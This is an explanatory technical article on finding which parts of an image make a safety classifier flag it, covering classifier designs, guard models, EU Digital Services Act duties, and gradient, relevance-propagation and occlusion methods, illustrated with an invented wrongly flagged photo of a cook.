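# Finding which parts of an image make a safety classifier flag it

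## What an image safety classifier does, and what "the part that triggered it" can mean

An image safety classifier scores a picture for violations of a content policy, the written rules on what a service allows, and flags the picture when the score passes a threshold. Social platforms run these classifiers on what users upload. Developers of image generators run them on each new picture before the user gets it, and people who assemble training data run them on images from the web. LAION, a group that publishes very large collections of captioned images, used two classifiers to report unsafe pictures in its datasets, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight classifiers. A human reviewer often confirms or overturns a classifier's flags.

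The output is usually brief. OpenAI's free moderation model returns an overall flag, a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, and the type of input (text or image) that triggered each category, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Only six of the categories apply to images. When an image triggers a category, the output doesn't show which part of the image was responsible.

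A classifier might wrongly flag a photograph as violence when it shows a cook holding a knife at a kitchen counter, where tomato sauce has spilled from a pan onto the chopping board and the cook's apron. Anyone who has to deal with the error will want to know which part of the picture triggered it. How fully that question can be answered depends first on how the classifier works.

### How a picture becomes a verdict

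Whatever its design, a classifier reaches its verdict by comparing a score with a threshold. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that is meant to be higher when the image is more likely to break the rules. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real violence but also flags more harmless images, such as photos of cooks.

Convolutional networks are the older design. They pass small filters over the picture, and each filter responds to a pattern, such as edges in the early layers and textures or parts of objects in later ones. Each filter's responses form a grid that keeps the rough layout of the picture. Near the end, the network typically averages each grid into a single number, and a last layer combines these averages into a weighted score for each class. NudeNet, one of the classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, uses a convolutional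 network called Xception, which turns a picture of 299 by 299 pixels into a final grid of 10 by 10 cells. The network therefore retains coarse location information until the averaging step removes it. Even before that step, a cell only loosely indicates location, because its value depends on an area of the picture much larger than its own square.

The other four conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* build on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns a picture into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector, and training on captioned images brings matching pictures and texts close together. A safety classifier needs only a small addition to this. Q16 compares the picture's vector with two learned vectors, one for morally positive images and one for negative ones. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion compares it with 20 stored concepts,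 "nude" and "porn" among them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector $v$ and the concept's vector $t$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

There is only one $v$ for the whole photograph. The same few hundred numbers encode the sauce, the blade and the kitchen tiles, and none of those numbers corresponds to a particular location in the image.

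The stage before $v$ still has locations. The common versions of CLIP process the picture with a transformer, which first cuts it into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 256 patches in a 16 by 16 grid. Each patch becomes a vector, its visual token. In every layer the tokens then exchange information through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token takes in from each of the others. An extra token that belongs to no patch gathers information from the rest and becomes $v$. Each visual token therefore has a known position in the picture, but after a few layers the token from the apron also carries information about the knife, so showing that a token mattered to the score does not prove that its patch did.

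Object detectors are the only design whose ordinary output includes a location. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites moderation systems that use YOLO, a family of fast detectors, to put bounding boxes around violations. The developer lists objects to find, such as guns, knives or exposed body parts. For each object it finds, the detector returns the four coordinates of a box, a class and a confidence score. A simple rule then flags the image if the score for any listed object passes the threshold. In the cook's photograph, the detector would correctly box the knife, and the mistake would lie in the rule that a knife means violence. The box shows only where the object is, but the detector's confidence can also depend on pixels outside the box, such as those showing the hand or the counter.

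Guard models, the newest design, are safety classifiers built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. They process an image's visual tokens and the words of a policy as one sequence, and answer in text. In 2024 this approach was still improvised. Qu and colleagues gave general-purpose VLMs three prompts, one of which told the model to ignore its own definition of unsafe, and needed a second language model to sort the rambling answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

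Current guard models produce the verdict directly. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a small model from the French company Mistral, has the operator write the policy as a yes/no question, for instance "Does this content promote violence?". The model computes a logit, a raw score, for each possible next token of its answer, and the classifier uses just two of them:

$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

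With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags the picture whenever the "yes" logit is larger than the other logit. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.9, which requires the "yes" logit to be larger by about 2.2. Operators can also rank pictures by the score, as Mistral points out in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). To find which parts of the picture triggered the flag, the gap between the logits is the natural thing to explain, because attribution divides a number like this among the parts of the input.

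Policies are often longer than one question. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which uses the rules of the social network Bluesky, describes each label in the prompt and then adds the community guidelines as the rationale. The model is supposed to base its verdict only on this text. In *SingGuard* (2026), the model returns "safe" or "unsafe", the title of the rule that the content triggered and, optionally, its reasoning. Under this definition, a risk that no active rule covers may be labelled safe. However, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models trained under one policy did far worse when the policy changed, so a model may still apply the policy from its training even when the operator's policy is in its prompt.

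New guard models now appear almost monthly. *LlavaGuard*, from 2025, gives a safety rating, a category and a rationale. SafeVision (Xu and colleagues) followed in October 2025 and gives either a label alone or a label with an explanation, depending on the prompt. That December, OmniGuard (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, *OMNIGUARD*, 2025) extended the approach to video and audio. The 2026 models include SingGuard in June, Shieldstral and *PolicyShiftGuard* in July, and *SafeAtlas-VL* in August. The most recent is JudiAct, from November (He, Cheng and colleagues, *Guarding with Judgment*, 2026). It checks requests to an AI assistant, and the assistant's answers, against written rules, then allows, warns, asks for verification or refuses.

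Inside a guard model, the visual tokens keep their places in the sequence, so there are image positions to trace the verdict back to. However, the verdict forms at a text position, after many layers have mixed information across tokens. ResponseGuard, the subject of *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), computes its verdict from a single vector that pools the request, the response and the image. That vector keeps as little information about location as CLIP's $v$. Some guard models can output locations, such as JudiAct, which can list image boxes as evidence after producing its verdict. Whether such boxes or a written rationale reflect the actual grounds for the verdict is a separate problem.

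### Who wants a location

Reviewers have the most immediate use for a marked region. Xu and colleagues describe human review as accurate but slow and expensive, and as a risk to the mental health of people who look at disturbing pictures all day. A marked region might let a reviewer check a flag faster and see less of the rest of the image. It might also make some flags possible to check at all. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard model for text, images, video and audio, criticises many specialised detectors for returning only a score, which leaves moderators unable to verify the rationale. The criticism is mainly of video and audio detectors, but it applies equally to image detectors that return only a score.

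Developers, by contrast, want locations so they can find shortcut features, which go with the label in the training data but are not what the policy is about. If the violent pictures in a training set contained a lot of red, then red alone might push the image of the cook over the threshold, along with every later image of spilled sauce. A developer can learn little from one wrong flag, but a hundred that all trace back to red patches would point to a problem to fix.

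The cook whose photograph has disappeared wants to know what to dispute, or perhaps what to crop. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, disable or demote content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The duty applies only if the service knows how to contact the user, and it doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising. The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, any use of automation in making it, the rule in question and why the content breaks that rule. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and precise enough for the user to appeal effectively. Under Article 20, online platforms above a certain size must also run a complaints system in which qualified staff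 supervise the decisions, so complaints can't be decided by automation alone.

Article 17 does not mention parts of an image, and a platform could probably satisfy it with a sentence. Platforms must submit their statements to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which shows about 3.8 billion of them for a recent six-month period, across every kind of content, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The sample record in the Commission's *API and Schema* has a free-text field for the facts, another for the explanation and two fields on automation, but none for a position inside an image. Still, the cook can reply that the stain is tomato if the statement says "the red stain on the apron looks like blood", but has nothing to answer if it says only "your photo shows violence".

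The wording of Article 17 is also ambiguous. The facts "relied on in taking the decision" are those that led to the decision, while the explanation of why the content breaks the terms is about what is wrong with the picture. These differ for the cook's photograph, and a reviewer needs something different from both.

### Three regions in one kitchen

The *decision region* is the part of the image whose change would change the classifier's score. In the cook's photograph it could be the sauce, in which case replacing it with yoghurt might bring the score below the threshold. It could also be the knife, the sauce and knife together with neither enough alone, or something unexpected, such as the dim light. Looking at the photograph is not enough to find the region, because it depends on the classifier and the policy. Finding it takes an experiment or a calculation on the model. A CLIP-based filter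 and a guard model may flag the same photograph because of different parts of it. A definition of the region also has to specify the type of change, because blurring the apron, blacking it out and painting it white can move the score by different amounts.

The *violation region* is the part of an image that a person applying the policy would mark as the breach, regardless of how the classifier responds. It depends on the policy. In the cook's photograph, the region is empty under a rule against violence, because nobody is being hurt, but it is the knife under the rules of a toddlers' app that bans visible blades. When Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, the share marked unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Each pair consists of an unsafe picture and a copy in which only the offending part has been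 edited, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, so the edited patch approximates the violation region.

That works less well for vaguer rules. The label "sexual" in the Bluesky policy covers content that suggests sexual intent "through poses, context, or partial nudity", and context is hard to mark with a box. People also disagree about whether a whole picture is unsafe. When Qu and colleagues labelled pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That disagreement carries over when someone uses human markings as the correct answer for a heat map, an overlay that scores each part of the picture by its supposed importance.

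*What a reviewer needs to see* is the parts of the image that show whether the flag is right. In the image of the cook, these are the tipped pan, the tomatoes on the board and perhaps an expression of annoyance rather than fear, because a person can tell from them that the red is sauce. These parts may have had no effect on the score, and they don't violate the policy.

An accurate explanation can still mislead. Suppose the stain on the apron did drive the score, and a heat map marks exactly that stain. Researchers call this map faithful because it matches what the model's decision depended on. But a hurried reviewer who looks only at the marked part sees a red smear beside a blade, and may well uphold the flag. A map that marked the knife instead might be more plausible, meaning more convincing to people, while being wrong about the model.

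In a photograph of a real stabbing, the differences between these meanings would be easy to miss. The wound and the blade might well drive the score, they are the breach, and the reviewer has to look at them, so a highlight over them is right in every sense. The regions differ mostly on wrong flags, which the reviewer is there to catch. A common way to grade a heat map is to measure its overlap with a box that a person drew around the breach. This method can't be used on the cook's photograph, which contains no breach.

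## Heat maps computed from gradients

The least computationally intensive way to look for a decision region is to calculate how sensitive the classifier's score is to each pixel. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score $f$ changes as the pixel value $x_i$ changes and every other value stays fixed. If the gradient is 0.02 for the red value of one pixel on the cook's apron, raising that value by 0.1 should raise the score by about 0.002. Developers already calculate gradients when they train a network, using backpropagation, which works from the output back through the layers. Continuing back to the pixels gives a number for each one in a single backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed displaying these numbers as a map.

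A gradient method gives a number for each of a pixel's three colour values, and these have to be combined to draw the map. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of a classifier for everyday objects, adds the three numbers and plots the absolute value of the sum, so a pixel that lowers the classifier's score looks as bright as one that raises it by the same amount.

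A gradient map shows how the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The cook and the reviewer usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as whether the flag would disappear if the sauce weren't there. The two answers can be very different.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Suppose that a classifier's violence score depends on the amount of red in the picture, $x_1$, and the amount of visible blade, $x_2$:

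$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

In the cook's photograph both are fully present, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Their sum is 2, but the score is capped at 1. Slightly reducing the red or the blade leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though the score would be 0 if both were absent. This is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to show that removing one input at a time also fails. In the photograph, removing only the knife leaves the score at 1 because the sauce is still there.

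Real networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* brightened photographs step by step from black, and the score for the correct class rose early, then barely changed as the image neared full brightness. Saturation probably affects confident flags most. Some of the flattening comes from the last step, which compresses a logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Computing the heat map from the logit instead of the probability avoids that part, but not saturation in earlier layers.

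Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with the problem by collecting gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, which stands for the absence of evidence, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

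The baseline in the example is $(0,0)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $(1,1)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and their sum is $2\alpha$. The gradient for the red is 1 until the sum reaches 1, at the halfway point, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5. Multiplying by the distance $x_1 - x'_1 = 1$ gives an attribution of 0.5 for the red, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for the blade.

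The two halves add up to 1, which is the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score. This property, called completeness, always holds for Integrated Gradients. Software has to approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise adding steps if the error is larger. Each step requires another gradient calculation, so the method is many times slower than a plain gradient map.

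They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and prove four other versions, each with its own set of requirements. Even a sound proof of this type doesn't settle which method to use. Consider a classifier that needs both red ($x_1$) and blade ($x_2$), with $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, and an image at $(1, 3)$. From a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to red, because red is the smaller value all along the path. A rival method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns half to each. Both sets of attributions sum to the classifier's score, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves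 call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

### Why the baseline changes the answer

The usual baseline for images is black. Because the formula multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is already black gets no attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. The black handle of the cook's knife would be missing from the map, as would a black handgun in a real case of violence. A baseline of any other plain colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour, so a red one would leave out the sauce.

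Blurring the photograph gives a baseline without a fixed colour that the method is blind to, but it removes fine detail and leaves broad areas of colour mostly intact. In the cook's picture, it might wipe out the thin blade while keeping half of the red. In the two-input example, that corresponds to a baseline of $(0.5, 0)$. The score now starts at 0.5 and reaches its ceiling a third of the way along the path. The red gets $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$ and the blade gets $1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The blade now looks twice as important as the red, although only the baseline has changed.

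Random noise can also serve as the baseline, although some noise pixels will happen to match the picture and drop out of the map. Averaging over many noise images reduces that problem, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that the user then has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline image by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For a flagged picture, a sensible choice is an image that the same classifier scores near zero. Whoever makes the map should check that score and record the baseline next to the map. If a black image already gets 0.3 for violence, the attributions account only for the rise from 0.3. Without a record of the baseline, a developer comparing maps may mistake a change of baseline for a change in the classifier.

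### Grad-CAM

Integrated Gradients and plain gradient maps give a number to every pixel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked instead with the grids of filter responses in the last convolutional layer, which are called feature maps. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score $y$, before it becomes a probability, with respect to every cell. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$, where $Z$ is the number of cells.
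3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative values with zero, and stretch the grid to the size of the picture.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose one feature map responds to red patches and has a weight of 0.6, another responds to blades and has a weight of 0.3, and a third responds to vegetables and has a weight of −0.4. A cell over the apron with responses of 2, 0 and 0 gets 1.2. A cell over the knife with responses of 0, 2 and 0 gets 0.6. A cell over the tomatoes on the chopping board with responses of 1, 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the last step turns into zero.

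Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the regions that support the chosen class, and negative cells are likely to belong to other objects in the picture. That makes sense for finding a cat next to a dog, but it discards information a reviewer could use when examining wrong flags. The tomatoes in this example counted against the violence verdict, yet they look the same as an empty kitchen tile on the finished map.

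The maps are coarse because they have only as many cells as the last layer's grid. That grid is 14 by 14 for VGG, a 2014 network that Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their tests. For the Xception network in NudeNet it would be 10 by 10, so each cell would cover about 30 by 30 pixels of the picture. The stretching in step 4 smooths these blocks, which can make the map look more precise than it is, especially because each cell also reflects pixels outside its own square. Earlier layers have finer grids, but maps made from them are worse at telling classes apart.

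Multiplying a Grad-CAM heat map by a pixel-level gradient map sharpens it. The fine detail comes from the pixel-level method, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that this method's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Sharp edges around the knife would therefore be weak evidence of why the classifier chose "violence".

The weighting is exact if the network averages its final grids and then takes a weighted sum, as the older safety classifiers typically do. Step 3 then repeats the classifier's arithmetic, and the cells add up to the logit apart from a constant. In networks with more layers after the grids, the weights only approximate what those layers do.

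### FullGrad and relevance propagation

People tend to expect a heat map to be brightest where the score is most sensitive, and its values to account for the whole score. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that no map with one number per input can guarantee both. In their example, the score equals $3x_1 + x_2$ at both $(4, 4)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$, so at each point it is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(10, 6)$ at the first point but $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the second, which reverses the order. This happens because the score follows a different formula near the baseline, where $x_2$ has the larger effect.

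Their alternative, FullGrad, also gives credit to the network's biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its inputs. For a network built from ReLU functions, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x \;+\; \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

In the saturated two-input example, the second part, which comes from the biases, receives the entire score, and the red and the blade still get nothing. A convolutional network applies the same bias at every cell of a grid, so the bias's contributions can be drawn as a map. FullGrad adds up these maps over all layers, but it first takes absolute values and rescales them, so the final map no longer accounts for the score exactly.

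Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total stay the same from layer to layer. Their basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, which is its activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$ of the connection:

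$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, the inputs receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5, so evidence against the verdict remains visible as a negative value.

Bach and colleagues stress that many different rules keep the total constant, so conservation alone can't show that a map is right. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, without its adjustments for numerical stability, the original rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor. That version has the same trouble with saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every possible image.

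### Transformers and guard models

Most current safety classifiers use transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps, but one can calculate a number for each patch token and arrange the numbers as a map. The last layer's output can't be used for this in CLIP, which takes the image's vector $v$ from the extra token alone. The patch tokens leaving that layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are exactly zero. Gradients in earlier layers are informative, although the tokens there have already exchanged some information.

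The score to explain is the similarity between $v$ and a text or a stored concept. For Stable Diffusion's filter, each concept that crossed its threshold could have its own map. Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, follow the gradient of this similarity back to the attention outputs of each layer and combine the results. They compared their method, MMEL, with six others on captioned web images by keeping only the highlighted regions and measuring how far the similarity fell. Grad-CAM did worst, with a drop of 4.96, against 1.99 for a plain gradient map and 0.92 for MMEL. This suggests that methods with a good record on convolutional networks should be tested again before they are used on CLIP. MMEL's lead over Grad-ECLIP, the gradient method it builds on, is much smaller. When they removed the highest-ranked parts of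 ImageNet pictures first, the average score during removal was 0.235 for MMEL and 0.246 for the better version of Grad-ECLIP, where lower is better. Grad-ECLIP did very slightly better when they restored the parts in the same order.

Relevance propagation needs new rules for transformers because attention multiplies weights and values that both depend on the image. Early versions skipped the MLP blocks, which process tokens one by one, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP (2024) has rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and takes one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which applies relevance rules to the operations that software records for backpropagation, so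 developers don't have to rewrite the method for every new architecture.

For a guard model, the score is the logit of a word such as "unsafe". Grad-CAM can be applied to this score, and Selvaraju and colleagues noted that it can explain a word in a caption or an answer. The difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe" is a better target than either alone, because a region that raises both equally has no influence on the verdict. Guard models are harder to explain because they also read the policy, and many write out their reasoning before the verdict. If the model has written that the apron is covered in blood, the word "unsafe" may depend mainly on that sentence. A gradient calculated with that sentence held fixed will then miss most of the influence of the red pixels, because they affected the verdict earlier, by leading the model to write "blood".

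Several recent methods try to handle long answers. GLIMPSE, from 2025, weights attention by its gradients and combines the result across layers and generated words. HETA, from 2026, adds second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested HETA, AttnLRP and five other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM that reasons before it answers. In one example, an officer's cap was important to the answer. Tracing only its direct contribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

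Yuan and colleagues also found that when a method ranks text and image tokens together, text tends to outrank the image, with answer options and even punctuation near the top. A guard model with a long policy in its prompt could well have the same problem, and ranking the image tokens separately is a simple precaution. AttnLRP did fairly well on image tokens alone. On MMStar, a benchmark of visual questions, removing the tokens it ranked highest reduced the likelihood of the model's response faster than with any of the other six existing methods. Its deletion score was 0.384 (lower is better), compared with 0.463 for HETA and 0.352 for VTRACE, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, which doesn't use gradients. AttnLRP also needs more memory than VTRACE, at 87 GB for about 3,000 tokens compared with 31 GB. All six benchmarks in the study test visual reasoning, so it is unknown how these methods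 would rank on safety verdicts. Plain Grad-CAM is probably not a good substitute because it failed on the older Qwen2.5-VL, as discussed later with the models that draw boxes and masks.

### Gradient maps on safety classifiers

An early test on safety classifiers checked whether the highlighted regions affected the verdict. In *Image Safeguarding*, Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) trained three convolutional classifiers to recognise sexually explicit, cyberbullying and self-harm images. They divided each of 585 images into regions and ranked them by their average value on a heat map. Then they masked the top region, the top two, and so on, until the verdict changed or they had masked ten regions.

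With FullGrad, the classification changed for 90.6% of the sexually explicit images, 82.0% of the cyberbullying images and 72.8% of the self-harm images. Grad-CAM and three related methods matched these figures in two categories and reached 79.5% for cyberbullying. Bethany and colleagues attribute the similarity to the maps mostly having their highest values in the same areas. The method used to segment the image mattered far more. For sexually explicit images, the success rate with the same FullGrad map ranged from 19.9% to 90.6% across segmentation methods.

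These results are better evidence than a convincing heat map, because they record how the classifier responded. They are still hard to interpret, because the masks covered about 35% of the image on average in the first two categories and 50% for self-harm, and hiding half of an image might change many verdicts wherever the mask falls. The comparison didn't include masking regions in random order, which would have shown how much the heat maps contributed.

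A more recent example is SafeLLaVA, a VLM with a small image safety classifier attached, called the visual guard module. Its developers published four Grad-CAM pictures for this classifier, showing an injury, stolen property, pills and an obscene gesture. In each, the map is brightest on the object that a person would point to, and the classifier's confidence is at least 96.4%. The developers conclude that the classifier relies on meaningful features, not on the background or accidental correlations.

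Four images can't support a conclusion that broad. The developers did not mask the highlighted regions to see whether the verdict changed, or report how often the maps highlight the background across a larger set. All four images contain something sensitive, so the decision region and the violation region probably overlap. The same model was 89.0% accurate on the developers' own benchmark of 4,031 images, so it misclassified roughly 440 of them. Maps of those mistakes would have been a much harder test of whether the background affects the verdict.

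## Removing parts of the image to see whether the flag goes away

Gradients describe what happens when pixels change very slightly. To find out what a large change would do, one can hide part of the picture, run the classifier again and compare the two scores. The name for this test is occlusion. If $x$ is the picture, $R$ is a region and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the picture with that region hidden, the importance of the region is

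$$I(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Suppose a classifier gives the cook's photograph a violence score of 0.91, and its threshold for flagging is 0.5. (All scores for this photograph are invented.) Hiding the knife lowers the score to 0.86, and hiding the sauce lowers it to 0.30. The importance of each is the drop in score, which is 0.05 for the knife and 0.61 for the sauce. The reviewer learns that the flag depends on the red area and would have remained without the knife. The reviewer therefore needs to check what the red substance is, and the tomatoes on the chopping board show that it is sauce.

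The numbers don't show why the red area matters. The classifier may respond to any large patch of red, or only to red that looks wet and splashed like blood. Recolouring the sauce green instead of hiding it would help to tell these apart. The two values also add up to 0.66, not 0.91, because the formula doesn't guarantee completeness as Integrated Gradients does. Hiding one thing at a time can also miss regions that matter only together, which a later section covers.

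Occlusion needs only the classifier's output, so it works without access to the network's internals. Anyone who can send images to OpenAI's moderation model, for example, can hide a region and compare the category scores. If a service returns only "safe" or "unsafe", they can tell whether hiding a region changes the verdict, but not how close it came to changing it.

### Sliding squares and random masks

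The simplest way to choose which regions to hide is to move a square across the picture. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the most likely label became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball with it. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the score was most sensitive to the wheel. Evidently, part of the network can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the classifier's output.

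The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and thought 35 pixels gave the best balance between sharpness and smoothness. In the cook's photograph, a very small square might never hide enough sauce to change the score, while a very large one might cover the sauce and blade together and give both the same importance. Unlike Grad-CAM, their occlusion maps also mark areas that raise the score when hidden, as the tomatoes might.

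The classifier has to run once for each position of the square. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a 29-pixel square three pixels at a time, which gives a 66-by-66 grid of positions, or 4,356 runs for one picture.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many places at once, at random. Their method works as follows:

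1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and keep or drop each cell with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, which softens the edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the picture by this mask, so that the dropped parts go dark, and record the classifier's score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and give each pixel the average score of the masked pictures in which it stayed visible.

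In symbols, with $M$ for a random mask and $\lambda$ for a pixel,

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(x \odot M) \,\big|\, M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of removal methods, points out that reading the formula as a plain average ignores the masks' soft edges.

The values are easy to misread because even a part of the image that has no effect on the classifier can get a value well above zero. Suppose that masks hide the knife and the sauce in the cook's photograph either completely or not at all, and that the four possible combinations are equally likely. The photograph scores 0.91 with both visible, 0.86 with only the sauce visible, 0.30 with only the knife visible, and 0.25 with neither. The sauce's value is the average of the two scores with the sauce visible, 0.885, and the knife's value is likewise 0.605. A wall tile that has no effect on the classifier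 is visible equally often in all four cases, so its value is the average of all four scores, 0.58. The knife's value is only 0.025 higher than the tile's.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, two convolutional networks. They call the method "heavy in computation", and some maps were still noisy, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes. Running a small convolutional classifier thousands of times per image is practical. A platform could hardly do this with a large guard model for every flag, but it might for appeals or for a sample of errors that a developer wants to study.

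Petsiuk and colleagues give an example that resembles a wrong flag. ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. A developer whose classifier wrongly flagged a hundred images because of red sauce could form a similar hypothesis, but would then have to check it against the training data.

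LIME, another common method, hides random combinations of superpixels (connected patches of similar colour) and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it with its default of 1,000 samples per picture. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) criticise LIME because its random sampling can produce different explanations each time it is run on the same picture.

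### What goes in the hole

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so hiding a region means filling it with other pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much the choice of filling matters, using 1,000 photographs of birds, 92.3% of which a classifier recognised. They replaced only the bird's pixels. The classifier still gave the right answer for 26.4% of the pictures when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they made it grey, 8.9% when they used a generative model to paint plausible content into the gap (inpainting), and 4.4% when they used random noise.

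Part of the reason is probably that blurred and grey birds keep their outline. A black hole in the shape of a knife keeps the knife's outline too, so if the cook's score stays at 0.86 with such a hole in the picture, the knife may matter more than the test indicates. A rectangular patch would remove the outline, but it would also hide some of the cook's hand. Blur can also remove too little information. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 pictures completely, the average confidence in the original class was still 0.32, whereas a random guess would give at most 0.003. Blurring would also leave much of the sauce's red, as it did in the blurred baseline for Integrated Gradients.

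The filling can also lower a score by itself. A photograph of a freight car scored 0.832 for that class, and 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out patches of the background instead and left the car in view, the score fell to 0.003. This is probably because the classifier had never been trained on pictures with grey patches in them, not because the background was far more important than the car.

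*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect systematically in classifiers for everyday objects. With parts of a flatworm picture blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the missing parts were important, unimportant or chosen at random. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the model's predictions were largely unrelated to the content. As a result, LIME maps made with different fill colours agreed with each other barely more than random maps did, and blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than blacking out random ones.

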